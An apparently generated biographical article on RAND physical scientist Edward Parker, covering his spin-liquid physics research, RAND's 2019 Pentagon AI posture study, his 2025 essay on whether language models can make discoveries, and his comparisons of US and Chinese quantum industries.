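# Edward Parker: from theoretical physics to emerging-technology policy at RAND

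## Physics training and the move to RAND

Edward Parker is a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US nonprofit that researches public policy. He trained as a theoretical physicist and finished his doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, at the end of 2017. He has worked at RAND since then, mostly on what new technologies mean for national security. Quantum technology is the largest part of that work, which also covers artificial intelligence and 5G mobile networks.

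Governments have to act on quantum technology before anyone knows how well it will work. Officials decide how much research to fund, which goods need an export licence and when to replace the encryption on federal networks, and each decision depends partly on a guess about how soon a working machine will exist. In Nextgov's *Quantum Tech Still Too Young to Warrant Export Controls, Defense Advisers Warn* (2022), Parker said general-purpose quantum computers were "still many years away" and that it was very hard to predict which country would build one, or when. Timing has since become a more pressing question. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected in *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026) that quantum sensors and computers would start to move from the laboratory into practical use within three to five years. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an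 executive order of June 22, 2026, set deadlines for federal systems to adopt encryption that can withstand a quantum computer.

### Computing, sensing and communications

Specialists usually divide quantum technology into three branches, and Parker's own reports keep to that division.

Quantum computers store information in qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a blend of two states, called a superposition. It is a physical object, such as an ion that can be at either of two energy levels. Each state in the blend has an amplitude, a number that may be negative or complex, and the square of its size gives the chance of finding the qubit in that state. Fully describing 50 qubits takes 2^50 amplitudes, about a million billion. But measuring the qubits returns only one string of 50 ones and zeros, so the machine can't simply try every answer at once and report the best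 one. A useful algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, and researchers know how to do this for only a few kinds of problem. These include simulating molecules and materials, and factoring large numbers, whose difficulty protects much of today's encryption.

Researchers have not settled on the best way to build a qubit. In *Podcast with Edward Parker, Physical Scientist at The RAND Corporation*, a 2022 interview by the quantum software company Classiq, Parker named superconducting circuits, trapped ions and cold neutral atoms among the candidates. He also explained that a quantum computer achieves "quantum supremacy" by doing any calculation, useful or not, that is too hard for the fastest ordinary supercomputer. At the time, he did not think it was clear that quantum computers had any applications yet.

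Quantum sensors make use of the fragility of quantum states. A slight change in gravity, motion or a magnetic field disturbs these states, so a device that tracks the disturbance can measure the change very precisely. Atomic clocks already work on quantum principles, and newer sensors could let a submarine or aircraft keep track of its position without GPS. But Parker told Classiq that most of these newer sensors work only in a laboratory, and that sensors for field use must also be small, light and rugged.

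Quantum communications means sending information in quantum states, usually those of single particles of light (photons). Its best-developed form is quantum key distribution. One party sends a stream of photons that carry random bits, and the other measures them. An eavesdropper who measures the photons will disturb some of them, so the two parties compare a sample of their bits to look for errors. If they find few enough, they turn the remaining bits into a secret key and use it to encrypt an ordinary message. Parker has doubts about how much this improves on the alternatives in practice.

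### Quantum magnets at Santa Barbara

Parker's field is theoretical hard condensed-matter physics, according to *Edward Parker, Physical Scientist, RAND Corporation*, a biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for his February 2024 testimony to that congressional advisory body. Condensed-matter physicists study how very large numbers of atoms behave together, and the "hard" branch covers crystals and metals rather than soft matter such as gels and polymers.

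Parker very probably studied at Brown University before the doctorate with which his professional biographies begin. The Brown University Physics Department's *2011 newsletter* lists an Edward T. Parker among that year's physics graduates and as joint winner of a prize for thesis preparation, and the email name "tparker" on the UCSB papers fits the middle initial. An Edward Parker of Brown also published a short note in *Mathematics Magazine*, Parker (2010), on the catenary, the curve of a hanging chain. It shows that the area under the curve divided by the curve's length is the same for any stretch of the curve.

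At Santa Barbara he modelled quantum magnetic materials on a computer. Many atoms behave like tiny bar magnets because their electrons have a property called spin. In a fridge magnet the spins line up, but in other materials neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. All the spins can do this on a square grid but not on a triangular one, because if the spins at two corners of a triangle point up and down, the third cannot oppose both. Physicists call this frustration. In a frustrated magnet, quantum fluctuations may keep the spins from settling into any regular pattern even at absolute zero, producing a state called a quantum spin liquid. Savary and Balents (2016), in *Quantum Spin Liquids*, stress that the spins in this state are massively entangled, so describing each spin separately cannot capture the whole.

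Spin liquids are relevant to computing because of how they respond to a disturbance. The disturbance can break up into pieces that move like particles, and in some spin liquids, carrying one piece around another changes the state of the whole system. The change depends on the pattern of the loops, or braid, and hardly at all on the exact path. A topological quantum computer would store and process information in such braids. Since a stray jolt at one spot cannot undo a braid, the machine should make fewer errors than one whose qubits are each exposed to noise. Helsel (2022) expresses this hope cautiously in the conference notice *Edward Parker, Physical Scientist, RAND Corporation, to present*, saying that the materials Parker studied in graduate school "might eventually be useful" for such machines.

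The clearest example of the work is *Finite-temperature behavior of a classical spin-orbit-coupled model for YbMgGaO4* (2018), which Parker wrote with Leon Balents, a theorist at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara. The compound holds magnetic ytterbium ions in flat triangular layers. Experimenters had cooled it to 0.048 degrees above absolute zero and found no magnetic order. The interaction between its spins has an energy equivalent to about 4 degrees above absolute zero, so order might have been expected at a much higher temperature. Many physicists took its absence as a sign of a spin liquid. Even if they were right, the bearing on computing was indirect, because this would have been a kind of spin liquid whose excitations can spread out through the crystal. Another group had already proposed a more ordinary explanation, that a perfect crystal would order into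 stripes and impurities in the real samples were disrupting the pattern.

Parker and Balents tested the more ordinary explanation at temperatures above zero. They replaced each quantum spin with a classical arrow, free to point in any direction, with an energy that depends on how neighbouring arrows point and on the direction of the bond between them. Six striped patterns have the lowest energy, with two opposite arrangements of the arrows for each of three stripe directions. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks an arrow and tries a random turn. It keeps the turn if the energy falls, but only sometimes if the energy rises, and less often the colder the system. After enough repetitions the arrows behave as they would at the chosen temperature. Earlier simulations of the model at these temperatures had used grids of at most 12 by 12 spins, too few for reliable results.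 The new ones used grids of up to 128 by 128, with as many as five million passes over the grid for each set of measurements.

In a perfect crystal, the arrows formed stripes at a single sharp transition, marked by a peak in the heat capacity that grew with the size of the grid. The two authors then added disorder by multiplying the strength of each bond by a random number close to one. With random changes of up to 20 or 30 per cent, depending on the version of the model, the peak vanished and no detectable long-range order remained in the simulation.

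The reason comes from an argument that Yoseph Imry and Shang-keng Ma first made in 1975 for a simpler magnet. In any given patch of crystal, the bonds along one of the three directions will by chance be a little stronger than the others, and running the stripes that way lowers the patch's energy. In a flat layer, this saving grows in proportion to the patch's width, as does the energy needed to form the boundary around it, so the boundary cannot prevent the crystal from breaking into patches however weak the disorder is. Parker and Balents added a step to the argument. The disorder favours a direction for the stripes but neither of the two opposite arrangements of arrows, so distant patches might still have shared the same arrangement. The simulation showed no sign of this, which Parker and Balents explain by noting that patches with one stripe direction are walled off from each other by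 patches with the other two.

This explanation of the missing order is possible but unproven. The real compound probably has strong quantum fluctuations, which classical arrows leave out, and the authors set the direction-dependent couplings at five to ten times their measured values to isolate their effect. It remains a conjecture that arbitrarily weak disorder would be enough, because the patches then grow larger than any grid they could simulate. They also acknowledged an unresolved conflict between their theoretical analysis, which pointed to an abrupt transition in the perfect crystal, and their simulation, which showed a continuous one. The paper appeared in *Physical Review B*, and later studies of the material cite it, including *Exact diagonalization study of the anisotropic Heisenberg model related to YbMgGaO4* (2020). The US Department of Energy provided most of the funding through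 a grant for Balents's theoretical work, which ran from 2008 to 2025 according to UC Santa Barbara's *Final technical report* (2025).

### Puzzles from the physics classroom

Parker has also written on his own about textbook problems, including two papers from his doctoral years. *An apparent paradox concerning the field of an ideal dipole* (Parker, 2016) is about the electric field of a positive and a negative charge squeezed together into a single point. The standard formula for this field has two parts, one for the field at a distance and one that exists only at the point itself. A student who assumes that the first part contributes no charge at the point and applies Gauss's law, which gives the charge from the field, gets a third of the correct answer. Parker showed that the first part supplies the missing two thirds, and derived a general formula for more complicated arrangements of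 charge.

*A relativistic gravity train* (Parker, 2017) starts from an old exercise about an object that falls through a tunnel along the Earth's diameter. In Newton's physics, the object swings back and forth with a period of √(3π/Gρ), where G is the gravitational constant and ρ is the density of the ball. The period is about 84 minutes for the Earth and would be the same for a marble of equal density. In relativity, the period also depends on how far out the object starts. If the object reaches nearly the speed of light, a clock travelling with it records nearly all the time near the turning points, while an outside clock records nearly all of it during the crossing.

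The third paper is from his RAND years, though it gives only a UCSB alumni address. *The Ricci decomposition of the inertia tensor for a rigid body* (Parker, 2023) examines how a solid object would spin in four or more dimensions. The quantity that relates the object's rate of spin to its angular momentum obeys the same symmetry rules as the curvature of spacetime in Einstein's theory. One component of that curvature, the Weyl tensor, can exist only in four or more dimensions and accounts for gravitational waves in empty space. Parker found that its counterpart for a spinning body is always zero, so it adds no new behaviour in higher dimensions.

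The *Edward Parker* page on the MaRDI portal, a German database of mathematical research, lists these papers together with articles on switchable antennas by an engineer of the same name, so readers looking them up should check affiliations. Parker has also kept up a link with academic physics by peer reviewing for *Quantum Science and Technology*, the *American Journal of Physics*, the *European Journal of Physics* and *Physica A*, and he has reviewed for an engineering-management journal.

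### RAND and its sponsors

RAND hires people by discipline and assigns them to interdisciplinary projects. "Physical scientist" is its title for researchers from physics, chemistry and related fields, whatever policy question they study. Michael Vermeer, who has written with Parker, holds the same title and has a doctorate in chemistry, according to Lawfare's *Michael Vermeer*. Staff belong to departments such as Engineering and Applied Sciences, which has over 300 engineers and scientists, according to XPRIZE's *Dr. Chris Pernin*. Research divisions, organized by subject and client, run the studies.

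RAND's research teams can be large and multidisciplinary. Parker told Classiq that his comparison of the American and Chinese quantum industries involved physicists, engineers, political scientists, graduate students and Chinese-language experts. A 2021 paper on 5G, listed on RAND's *Daniel Gonzales* page, has twelve authors, with Parker sixth. His name on a RAND report may therefore mean that he led the study or that he contributed one part of it, and the order of authors may indicate which.

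Most RAND studies begin with a sponsor, a government office or other body that pays for research to answer a question. A researcher may work for several sponsors. IEEE Systems Council's *N. Peter Whitehead* describes a RAND engineer with projects for a Pentagon research office, Army intelligence and the federal disaster agency. Nextgov reported that the sponsor of Parker's comparison with China was within the office of the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. Sponsorship shapes which questions RAND takes up, but Parker told Classiq, "We do not write the conclusion before starting the research." That is an employee's account of his employer, but his published reports set out their methods, and readers can check them.

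RAND does much of its government work through federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which outside organizations run under long-term contracts with a department. Federal rules give these centers more access to government and company data than an ordinary contractor gets, and in return require them to stay independent and free of conflicts of interest. RAND is a nonprofit that operates several FFRDCs and also has other clients, although Nextgov called RAND an FFRDC. Two of the centers recur in Parker's reports. The National Defense Research Institute works for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defense agencies. The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center works for the Department of Homeland Security, whose concerns include the security of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure,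 and therefore the encryption that protects them.

Parker's job title is the same in the dated notices from 2022 and 2024 and in undated biographies, but the biographies differ on his subjects. Lawfare's *Edward Parker* lists his focus as quantum technology and cybersecurity and mentions artificial intelligence only as something he has researched at RAND. Just Security's *Edward Parker* and AI Frontiers' *Edward Parker* list AI among his current topics. By 2019 he had joined a RAND study of the Pentagon's readiness for AI.

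## Artificial intelligence in his work, 2019 to 2026

The study originated in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, passed in August 2018, in which Congress required the Pentagon to report on advances in AI and on its own ability to compete in the field. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon had created that June to spread the use of AI across the armed forces, commissioned RAND to make an independent assessment. RAND published it in December 2019 as *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, by Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues.

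Parker is the third of its 24 authors. Danielle Tarraf, William Shelton and Parker come first, out of alphabetical order, and the other 21 follow in two alphabetical groups, so the first three probably did more of the work than most. Neither the preface nor the acknowledgements shows which parts Parker wrote, but a footnote on the team's skills lists quantum physics alongside machine learning, game theory and software engineering.

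### How the team judged the Pentagon

In January 2019, a few weeks into the work, members of the team met the congressional staff who had drafted the law. The staff wanted to know whether the department was set up to build and buy AI. They did not want a ranking against China or Russia. They already had plenty of reports on possible military uses, though they thought some "myth busting" would help.

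The team also avoided settling on a definition of AI, since the people they interviewed could not agree on one. They asked how well the department could build or acquire, test and maintain such technologies at scale, meaning in full use across the department and not just in trials. They broke the question into six dimensions:

- **Organization:** strategy, money and who has authority over what.
- **Advancement:** research, prototypes and testing.
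- **Adoption:** buying systems, putting them into service and changing working methods to suit them.
- **Innovation:** the internal culture and the means of bringing in outside ideas.
- **Data:** the information itself, the rules for using it and the computers that hold it.
- **Talent:** finding, training and keeping skilled people.

Most of the evidence came from interviews. The team held 68 with government officials, 59 of them in the Defense Department, and 34 with people outside government, 25 in industry and nine at universities. The companies ranged from Amazon and Microsoft to defense contractors, banks and hospitals. The team also conducted six historical case studies and reviewed the Pentagon's spending on AI. The spending review is in an annex closed to the public.

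The interviews were broad but shallow. Tarraf and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of interviewees had depended partly on access, that they had wanted to include more companies, and that they had left out the intelligence agencies and the national laboratories.

### What deep learning could do in 2019

Much of the excitement about AI at the time came from deep learning. A deep-learning system is a neural network, a mathematical model with many layers of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer changes the numbers until the model's answers fit a large set of examples, such as photographs that people have labelled. The trained model then searches new data for the same patterns, which takes much less computing power than training.

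The team credited this method with breakthroughs in recognizing images, speech and text. A related method, deep reinforcement learning, trains a system to make a series of decisions using rewards that arrive only later. Systems trained this way had beaten champions at Go and the video game StarCraft II. But training was inefficient and results were hard to reproduce, so the team doubted how useful the method would be outside games and simulations.

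They saw several obstacles to military use. Deep-learning systems were brittle, and an adversary could fool them with specially altered inputs. An algorithm built for one task seldom worked on another. Commercial systems also relied on a good connection to distant data centres for retraining, and troops in the field might not have one.

A system that worked well commercially might still be optimised for the wrong measure. Commercial search tools favoured precision, the share of flagged objects that are correct, over recall, the share of all targets that are found. Suppose a set of satellite photographs contains ten missile launchers. A system that flags four objects, all of them launchers, has perfect precision but only 40 per cent recall. Another that flags 30 objects, including nine launchers, has 30 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall. An analyst looking for missile launchers would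 rather have the second system and discard the false alarms.

The team's most serious technical concern was testing. They wrote that existing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications performed well and safely. Engineers usually check a safety-critical control system by mathematical proof or extensive simulation. Proofs are hard to extend to large systems, simulations give no firm guarantee, and both can leave out something important about the real world. Some companies monitored their systems in use instead. That works only if people can spot a failure early, tolerate its consequences and switch the system off. A commander in battle may not be able to do any of these.

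How much this mattered depended on how the military used AI. The team sorted military applications into three overlapping categories and estimated when each could be in use at scale if the department began investing properly in 2019. The estimates were for new systems, since weapons such as the Patriot already relied on older forms of AI.

| Category | Conditions | Examples | Use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
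| Enterprise AI | Controlled setting, ample data and computing, slow pace, recoverable mistakes | Personnel, finance and health records | Within 5 years |
| Mission-support AI | Between the other two | Project Maven, which helps analysts search drone video | 5 to 10 years |
| Operational AI | Hostile setting, scarce data and computing, fast pace, grave mistakes | Patriot missile defense, Aegis combat system | More than 10 years |

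These judgments predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. The large language models behind such chatbots learn mainly by predicting text, which nobody has to label by hand. One model can also do many kinds of work, so the finding that each application needed its own handcrafted algorithm is out of date. By late 2026 the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The team had warned that breakthroughs in AI are hard to predict. Their timetable can't be fully assessed yet, because the period for mission-support AI runs to 2029 and the period for operational AI starts only then.

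### A department "significantly challenged"

The team concluded that the Pentagon was "significantly challenged" on all six dimensions. Their 2021 summary for general readers, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues), more bluntly called the department "poorly positioned".

The JAIC was a large part of the problem. It was supposed to coordinate every AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year, but it could neither direct spending nor stop a project. Its mission was too vague to plan around, it had no five-year road map, and many people inside and outside the department did not know what it was for. The Pentagon's AI strategy had no starting measurements or targets, so nobody could tell whether it was working. The armed services also had different priorities, with the Army concentrating on AI for combat and the Air Force on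 data and infrastructure.

Data was a more basic problem, because offices guarded their records or stored them in incompatible systems, and often didn't record what a figure meant. The team gave the example of an Army database that lists a number of tanks at a base. The figure might mean the tanks that work, the tanks that belong to one unit or every tank on the site. Problems with the quality and availability of data had affected both Project Maven and a JAIC project to predict equipment failures.

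Hiring was slow, salaries were lower than in industry, and the department had no agreed way to identify the AI specialists it already employed. Researchers in different military laboratories knew of each other's work mainly through personal contacts, and developers seldom met the people who would use their systems. The team eventually treated advancement and adoption together, because AI developers build, deploy and retrain systems in repeated cycles. Those cycles did not fit the Pentagon's usual sequence of development, purchase and maintenance.

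The team made 11 recommendations, four of them strategic:

- Give the organizations responsible for spreading AI the authority and resources to do so.
- Work with companies and universities to improve the testing of AI.
- Treat data as a critical resource, and share more of it.
- Make it easier for specialists to move between the department, industry and universities.

The other seven recommendations were more specific. The JAIC and the services' AI organizations should each write a five-year road map with measurable goals, and every AI project should have a budget for testing. The JAIC should also lead a review of the whole department's AI investments every year or so.

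The first strategic recommendation would probably have strengthened the JAIC, which had paid for the study, and that is a reason for some caution. But the team also criticized the center at length, and the center did legally lack authority over budgets. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which also took over the chief data officer's work, though the study may have had little to do with this change.

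AI remained a side interest for Parker. In 2022 he told Classiq that he had done "a little bit" of research on AI and 5G. His 5G work includes the 2021 team paper, and Lawfare describes his interest as being in 5G policy.

### Can a language model make a discovery?

Parker returned to AI in June 2025 with the article *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries*. RAND posted it on June 10, and AI Frontiers, a site for commentary on AI, ran it two days later. Parker expected language models to produce increasingly impressive scientific ideas, but doubted that any of them would soon be indisputably a discovery.

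He started from a claim by Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, that the company's new models, o3 and o4-mini, were the first that top scientists credited with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". Parker thought that a real discovery could help to settle the stale argument over whether language models are intelligent, because a model by definition cannot have copied a new scientific prediction from its training data, and a laboratory can test whether the prediction is true. High exam scores do not settle the argument, because a model may have seen the questions in training, and the merits of AI art are a matter of taste.

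Parker readily acknowledged that AI had already contributed to discoveries. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which earned its creators a Nobel Prize. But he regarded most of these successes as computational, because people had understood the problem well and the machine did an extremely hard calculation. He thought AI would show understanding if it produced a new concept, like Darwin's natural selection, that makes a person say "I get it now" once someone explains it and lets them build on it. He had found no case of a language model producing such a concept.

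He thought the first success would most likely come in pure mathematics, because a computer can check a proof line by line. But he said that anyone can produce a correct new result by chaining together a few known facts, and that the hard part is finding one that matters. Researchers judge what matters partly by beauty and fashion, so some experts would call a model's idea groundbreaking while others dismissed it as obvious. Scientists would also exchange ideas with the models, which would make it hard to say afterwards who deserved the credit. He expected this "messy middle ground" to last for several years, but said he hoped to be wrong.

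The weak step in the argument is from disagreement over what is interesting to disagreement over every discovery. Mathematicians sometimes agree that a question is important decades before anyone can answer it. If a model then answers it, and specialists or a computer confirm the answer, there is little reason to dispute its importance.

The forecast held up for a while. In January 2026 Slashdot quoted Nikita Zhivotovskiy, a statistician at Berkeley, as saying that language models seemed "to mainly combine existing results, sometimes incorrectly". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, admitted that the models were not there yet.

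AI systems reached that point, at least in mathematics, eleven months after Parker had said it would take several years. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was very quick to check and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

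Some of the article has aged better. Parker was right to look to mathematics first, and people still argue about credit. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves authorship for humans, while Anthropic lists its model as an author. Parker's distinction between an answer and an insight also still applies. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that the real goal is understanding.

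A mathematical proof also falls outside the test Parker began with, which requires a prediction that a laboratory confirms. In 2016, the biologist Hiroaki Kitano had set a similar goal of developing an AI system that could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. In Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, some researchers thought this could happen soon, while others questioned whether autonomous AI scientists were possible or even desirable.

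### Views on AI risk

Parker does not appear to have taken a public position on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), on humans losing control of AI, or on human extinction. He came closest in an aside in the 2025 article, where he noted that AI systems capable of scientific discovery could raise questions about how to regulate them, because some discoveries can be dangerous. He did not say which discoveries he meant or what rules he would favour.

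The 2019 study raised concerns about unsafe AI, in the sense of systems that fail in use. It left out ethical principles at the JAIC's direction, as a Pentagon advisory board was already drafting them. Michael Vermeer, who has written with Parker on encryption, led RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but Parker did not co-write it.

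## Comparing national quantum industries, 2021 to 2024

From 2021 to 2023, Parker wrote or led four RAND publications on how soon quantum technology might become useful and which countries are best at it. In 2024, he testified on the subject to the commission that advises Congress on China.

The first publication, *Commercial and Military Applications and Timelines for Quantum Technology* (Parker, 2021), was written quickly for the Defense Department, which wanted a series of short reviews of emerging technologies, drawn from open sources and without policy advice. Parker, the sole author, finished the research in July 2020 at RAND's Cyber and Intelligence Policy Center, part of the division that operates the National Defense Research Institute.

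His timetable depended largely on how much entanglement each device needs, because entanglement is fragile and hard to maintain between many particles. Most sensors need very little, so he thought that quantum navigation without GPS might be ready within a few years. Quantum computers need a great deal, so he thought they might have some niche uses within five years but put the most important ones at least ten years away. Companies in Europe, China and Japan were already using quantum key distribution (QKD).

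Parker found no overall leader, since the United States was ahead in computing and China in communications. He could not confirm the $10 billion that China was reported to be spending on a quantum research centre in Hefei, and he saw some evidence that the figure came from a mistranslation.

### How to measure a quantum industry

In *An Assessment of the U.S. and Chinese Industrial Bases in Quantum Technology*, Parker, Gonzales and colleagues (2022) tried to make such comparisons more reliable by using measurements that a government could repeat every few years. The Pentagon's director for technology and manufacturing industrial base sponsored the work, which was done in RAND's Acquisition and Technology Policy Center. Four of Parker's ten co-authors worked with him again on the 2023 study of allied nations. Daniel Gonzales had led a study on protecting defense contractors from cyberattack,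 Richard Silberglitt and Christopher Eusebi had used patents to track new technologies, and Jon Schmid had studied how China's incentives for researchers affect what they publish.

The team chose 31 metrics in four groups. The research metrics cover the number of scientific papers, their influence and how many institutions produce them. The government metrics cover the size, growth and stability of public funding. The industry metrics cover companies' size, age, funding and dependence on foreign suppliers. The technical metrics cover patents and the performance of the best prototypes.

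For the research metrics, the team collected 46,016 papers from 2011 to 2020. They took keywords from papers plainly about quantum technology, had two specialists pick the most distinctive, and searched a large journal database for those terms. They counted a paper as highly cited if it was in the top tenth worldwide for its field and year. This was meant to correct for the many weak papers that resulted when China paid researchers to publish.

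| Field | All papers, US | All papers, China | Highly cited, US | Highly cited, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 7,319 | 7,050 | 1,381 | 630 |
| Communications | 2,524 | 6,440 | 433 | 577 |
| Sensing | 1,240 | 1,539 | 235 | 148 |

The United States published slightly more quantum computing papers than China, but more than twice as many highly cited ones. In sensing, China published more papers overall, but the United States published more highly cited ones. China led in communications on both measures, though by a smaller margin among highly cited papers. In all three fields, an American paper was about twice as likely as a Chinese one to be highly cited, so China needed about twice as many papers to stay ahead, which it had only in communications. The two countries' counts overlap because a paper with American and Chinese authors counts for both.

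To see whether a few institutions dominated, the team used an index from antitrust law that adds up the squares of the institutions' shares. If four funders each support a quarter of the research, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and dividing one by the index gives the number of funders. China's index for research funding was 0.273, equivalent to fewer than four equal funders, while the American index was 0.141, equivalent to about seven.

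The same index shows a different pattern for published papers. American papers were spread as widely as if 94 institutions had published equally, and Chinese papers more widely still, as if about 123 had. So although China's research funding and breakthroughs are centralized, with most of the breakthroughs coming from one national laboratory in Hefei, many universities take part in the research.

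### Money and machines

The team could not establish how much the Chinese government spends. Jian-Wei Pan, the physicist who leads the Hefei laboratory, co-wrote an article that put national spending at $84 million a year for 2016 to 2020. A provincial newspaper reported plans to give his laboratory alone $2.95 billion a year, 35 times as much. The team's China specialists said that Chinese officials often announce ambitious budgets that never materialize. The US government was spending $450 million to $710 million a year, so either country might have been ahead. The team did not find the $10 billion figure in Chinese-language media and blamed the difference between the Chinese and English systems for counting large numbers.

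Private investment was much more lopsided. American start-ups had announced $1.28 billion in venture capital, most of it for three firms, while the Chinese start-ups the team identified had announced $44 million. A Chinese business report had counted over 4,200 "quantum" companies, but the team estimated that Chinese universities had awarded only about 1,700 doctorates in the field. Pan had complained about firms selling quantum skin care. The team settled on 13 Chinese companies that seemed to be doing serious research.

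The technical gap was smaller. In June 2021 the Hefei laboratory reported a 66-qubit computer similar in design to one Google had described in 2019, which brought China roughly level with the United States in superconducting qubits. The United States still led in most other types of qubit. In communications, a Chinese satellite had shared entangled photons between places 1,200 kilometres apart, though at only about one pair a second. The longest comparable distance over cable was 96 kilometres, between Sicily and Malta. China was behind in sensing, as Pan acknowledged.

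These comparisons have large gaps. The team relied on public sources and on non-proprietary conversations with nine industry organizations, so secret military programmes and unpublished company research are missing. They searched for papers with English keywords, did not examine China's supply chains, and agreed with the sponsor to leave out the skilled workforce. The count of Chinese companies is not comparable with the count of 182 American ones, which came from a much fuller search.

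Parker did not want readers to put too much weight on the ranking. He told Nextgov that it was "even more important" to be prepared for quantum computers wherever they first appeared. He also resisted treating the field as an arms race. "Quantum has a lot of peacetime applications," he told a conference, according to Inside Quantum Technology's *Analyzing the Quantum Computing Relations Between China and the U.S*.

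### What allies add

About half of American quantum papers have a foreign co-author, most often from China, and more than half of the graduate students in relevant fields at American universities are foreign nationals. American companies also buy essential parts overseas, such as Finnish refrigerators that cool qubits almost to absolute zero. In *Promoting Strong International Collaboration in Quantum Technology Research and Development*, Parker (2023) concluded that the United States could not advance the field alone and asked how openly it should work with other countries.

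Parker expected international cooperation on quantum computing to remain informal, between individual scientists and companies. He did not expect governments to build a quantum computer together as they had built the International Space Station. Joint projects on that scale work best when everyone knows what to build and the result has no direct military use, and quantum computing met neither condition.

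The paper proposes that American policy aim for access to the best version of any quantum technology that could significantly improve the economy or national security. Access is easier to achieve than leadership, since the United States could buy a device from an ally or use the ally's computer over the internet. Parker was even willing to let China lead in technologies that American experts were confident would not be useful. The weakness of this goal is that it relies on experts correctly judging early on which technologies will be useful, in a field where Parker repeatedly stresses how little anyone can predict.

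Later that year, *An Assessment of U.S.-Allied Nations' Industrial Bases in Quantum Technology* (Parker, Silberglitt and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to U.S. allies. Gonzales, Schmid and Eusebi were again among the nine authors. In his testimony, Parker cited the study's finding that the United States and China each produce far more quantum research and patents than any other country. He also cited it on how much the United States and its allies invest in each other's quantum companies.

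### "Fast followers"

Parker (2024) gave the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission his most direct assessment on February 1, 2024, in *The Chinese Industrial Base and Military Deployment of Quantum Technology*. Speaking for himself and not for RAND or its sponsors, he said Chinese researchers were "impressively fast followers" in many areas but rarely at the true forefront, except in quantum communications. He judged that the United States was ahead, though not always by much, in every quantum technology likely to give an operational military advantage.

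The second judgment depends on his view that QKD and quantum radar, two areas in which China has invested heavily, are unlikely to give an advantage. His doubts about QKD are practical. The signal fades after a few hundred kilometres of optical fibre, so long lines generally need relay stations that decode the key and encode it again, and a spy could attack any of them. China's line from Beijing to Shanghai is 2,000 kilometres long. When a Chinese satellite secured a video call between China and Austria, it stored the keys on board as it flew from one country to the other. An attacker can also hack the computers at either end. The US National Security Agency and its British counterpart advise against QKD for sensitive government communications.

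A quantum radar would create pairs of entangled photons, send one of each pair towards a target and keep the other. Comparing the returning photons with their stored partners would help distinguish a faint echo from background noise. In theory, this could improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of four. But a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, so the range would grow by only 41 per cent (the fourth root of four is about 1.41). The best receiver design that Parker knew of in 2020 could achieve only a factor of two, which would extend the range by 19 per cent. No design could yet track a target's speed, which ordinary radar can do, and researchers had built only tabletop versions. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had concluded that quantum radar would not improve American capabilities.

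These are good reasons for doubt, but they do not apply to all of China's strengths. The 2022 study classed 35 per cent of China's communications papers as QKD or closely related work. Excluding such papers for both countries, China still published more than twice as many communications papers as the United States. It was also the only country to have entangled two quantum memories over a long distance, a step towards networks of quantum computers and sensors. Parker and his co-authors had called such networks probably the most valuable long-term use of quantum communications. If they turn out to have military uses, the claim that the United States leads in every area will be hard to defend.

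The exclusions matter more in sensing. The team put quantum radar in a broader category, quantum imaging, which made up 41 per cent of China's sensing papers and 16 per cent of America's. Leaving out that category moves the United States from second place to first, even without considering citations. But the category also includes ghost imaging, which forms pictures from very weak light, even through smoke or cloud. In 2021 Parker thought ghost imaging might be on the market within a few years and useful for military surveillance, so some of the Chinese work the team excluded may be valuable.

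Parker noted that American and allied navies had publicly tested quantum sensors in a 2022 exercise and that he knew of no similar Chinese test, but a military that keeps its tests secret will look behind even if it is not. He also found that most of China's military universities were not among the country's leading quantum publishers, based only on English-language papers. He acknowledged that Beijing might assess the value of these technologies differently, and some American allies already do. The European Union plans a continental QKD network, and Portugal's armed forces are investing in QKD for military use.

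Parker thought the restrictions President Biden ordered in 2023 on American investment in Chinese quantum companies would make little difference. He knew of no American money in those companies, and private firms played a small part in China's effort anyway. Alibaba and Baidu had just closed their quantum laboratories. *How Innovative Is China in Quantum?* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, interpreted the retreat of large companies as a sign that the state was tightening its control of the research.

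### The dispute over export controls

Parker opposes broad export controls partly because so little is known about the technology's final form. The refrigerators that one kind of quantum computer needs might be essential in ten years, or irrelevant if another kind wins, so officials cannot tell which parts to restrict. Even if they could, European and Japanese companies make many of the important parts, and a ban might encourage China to make its own.

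He also worried that export controls could do harm at home. Quantum start-ups had no dependable revenue, and some told the 2022 team that controls threatened their existence. Companies have an interest in saying so, and Parker advised officials to let industry inform their decisions but not determine them. Universities could suffer too, because under American law, sharing restricted knowledge with a foreign student in the United States can count as an export.

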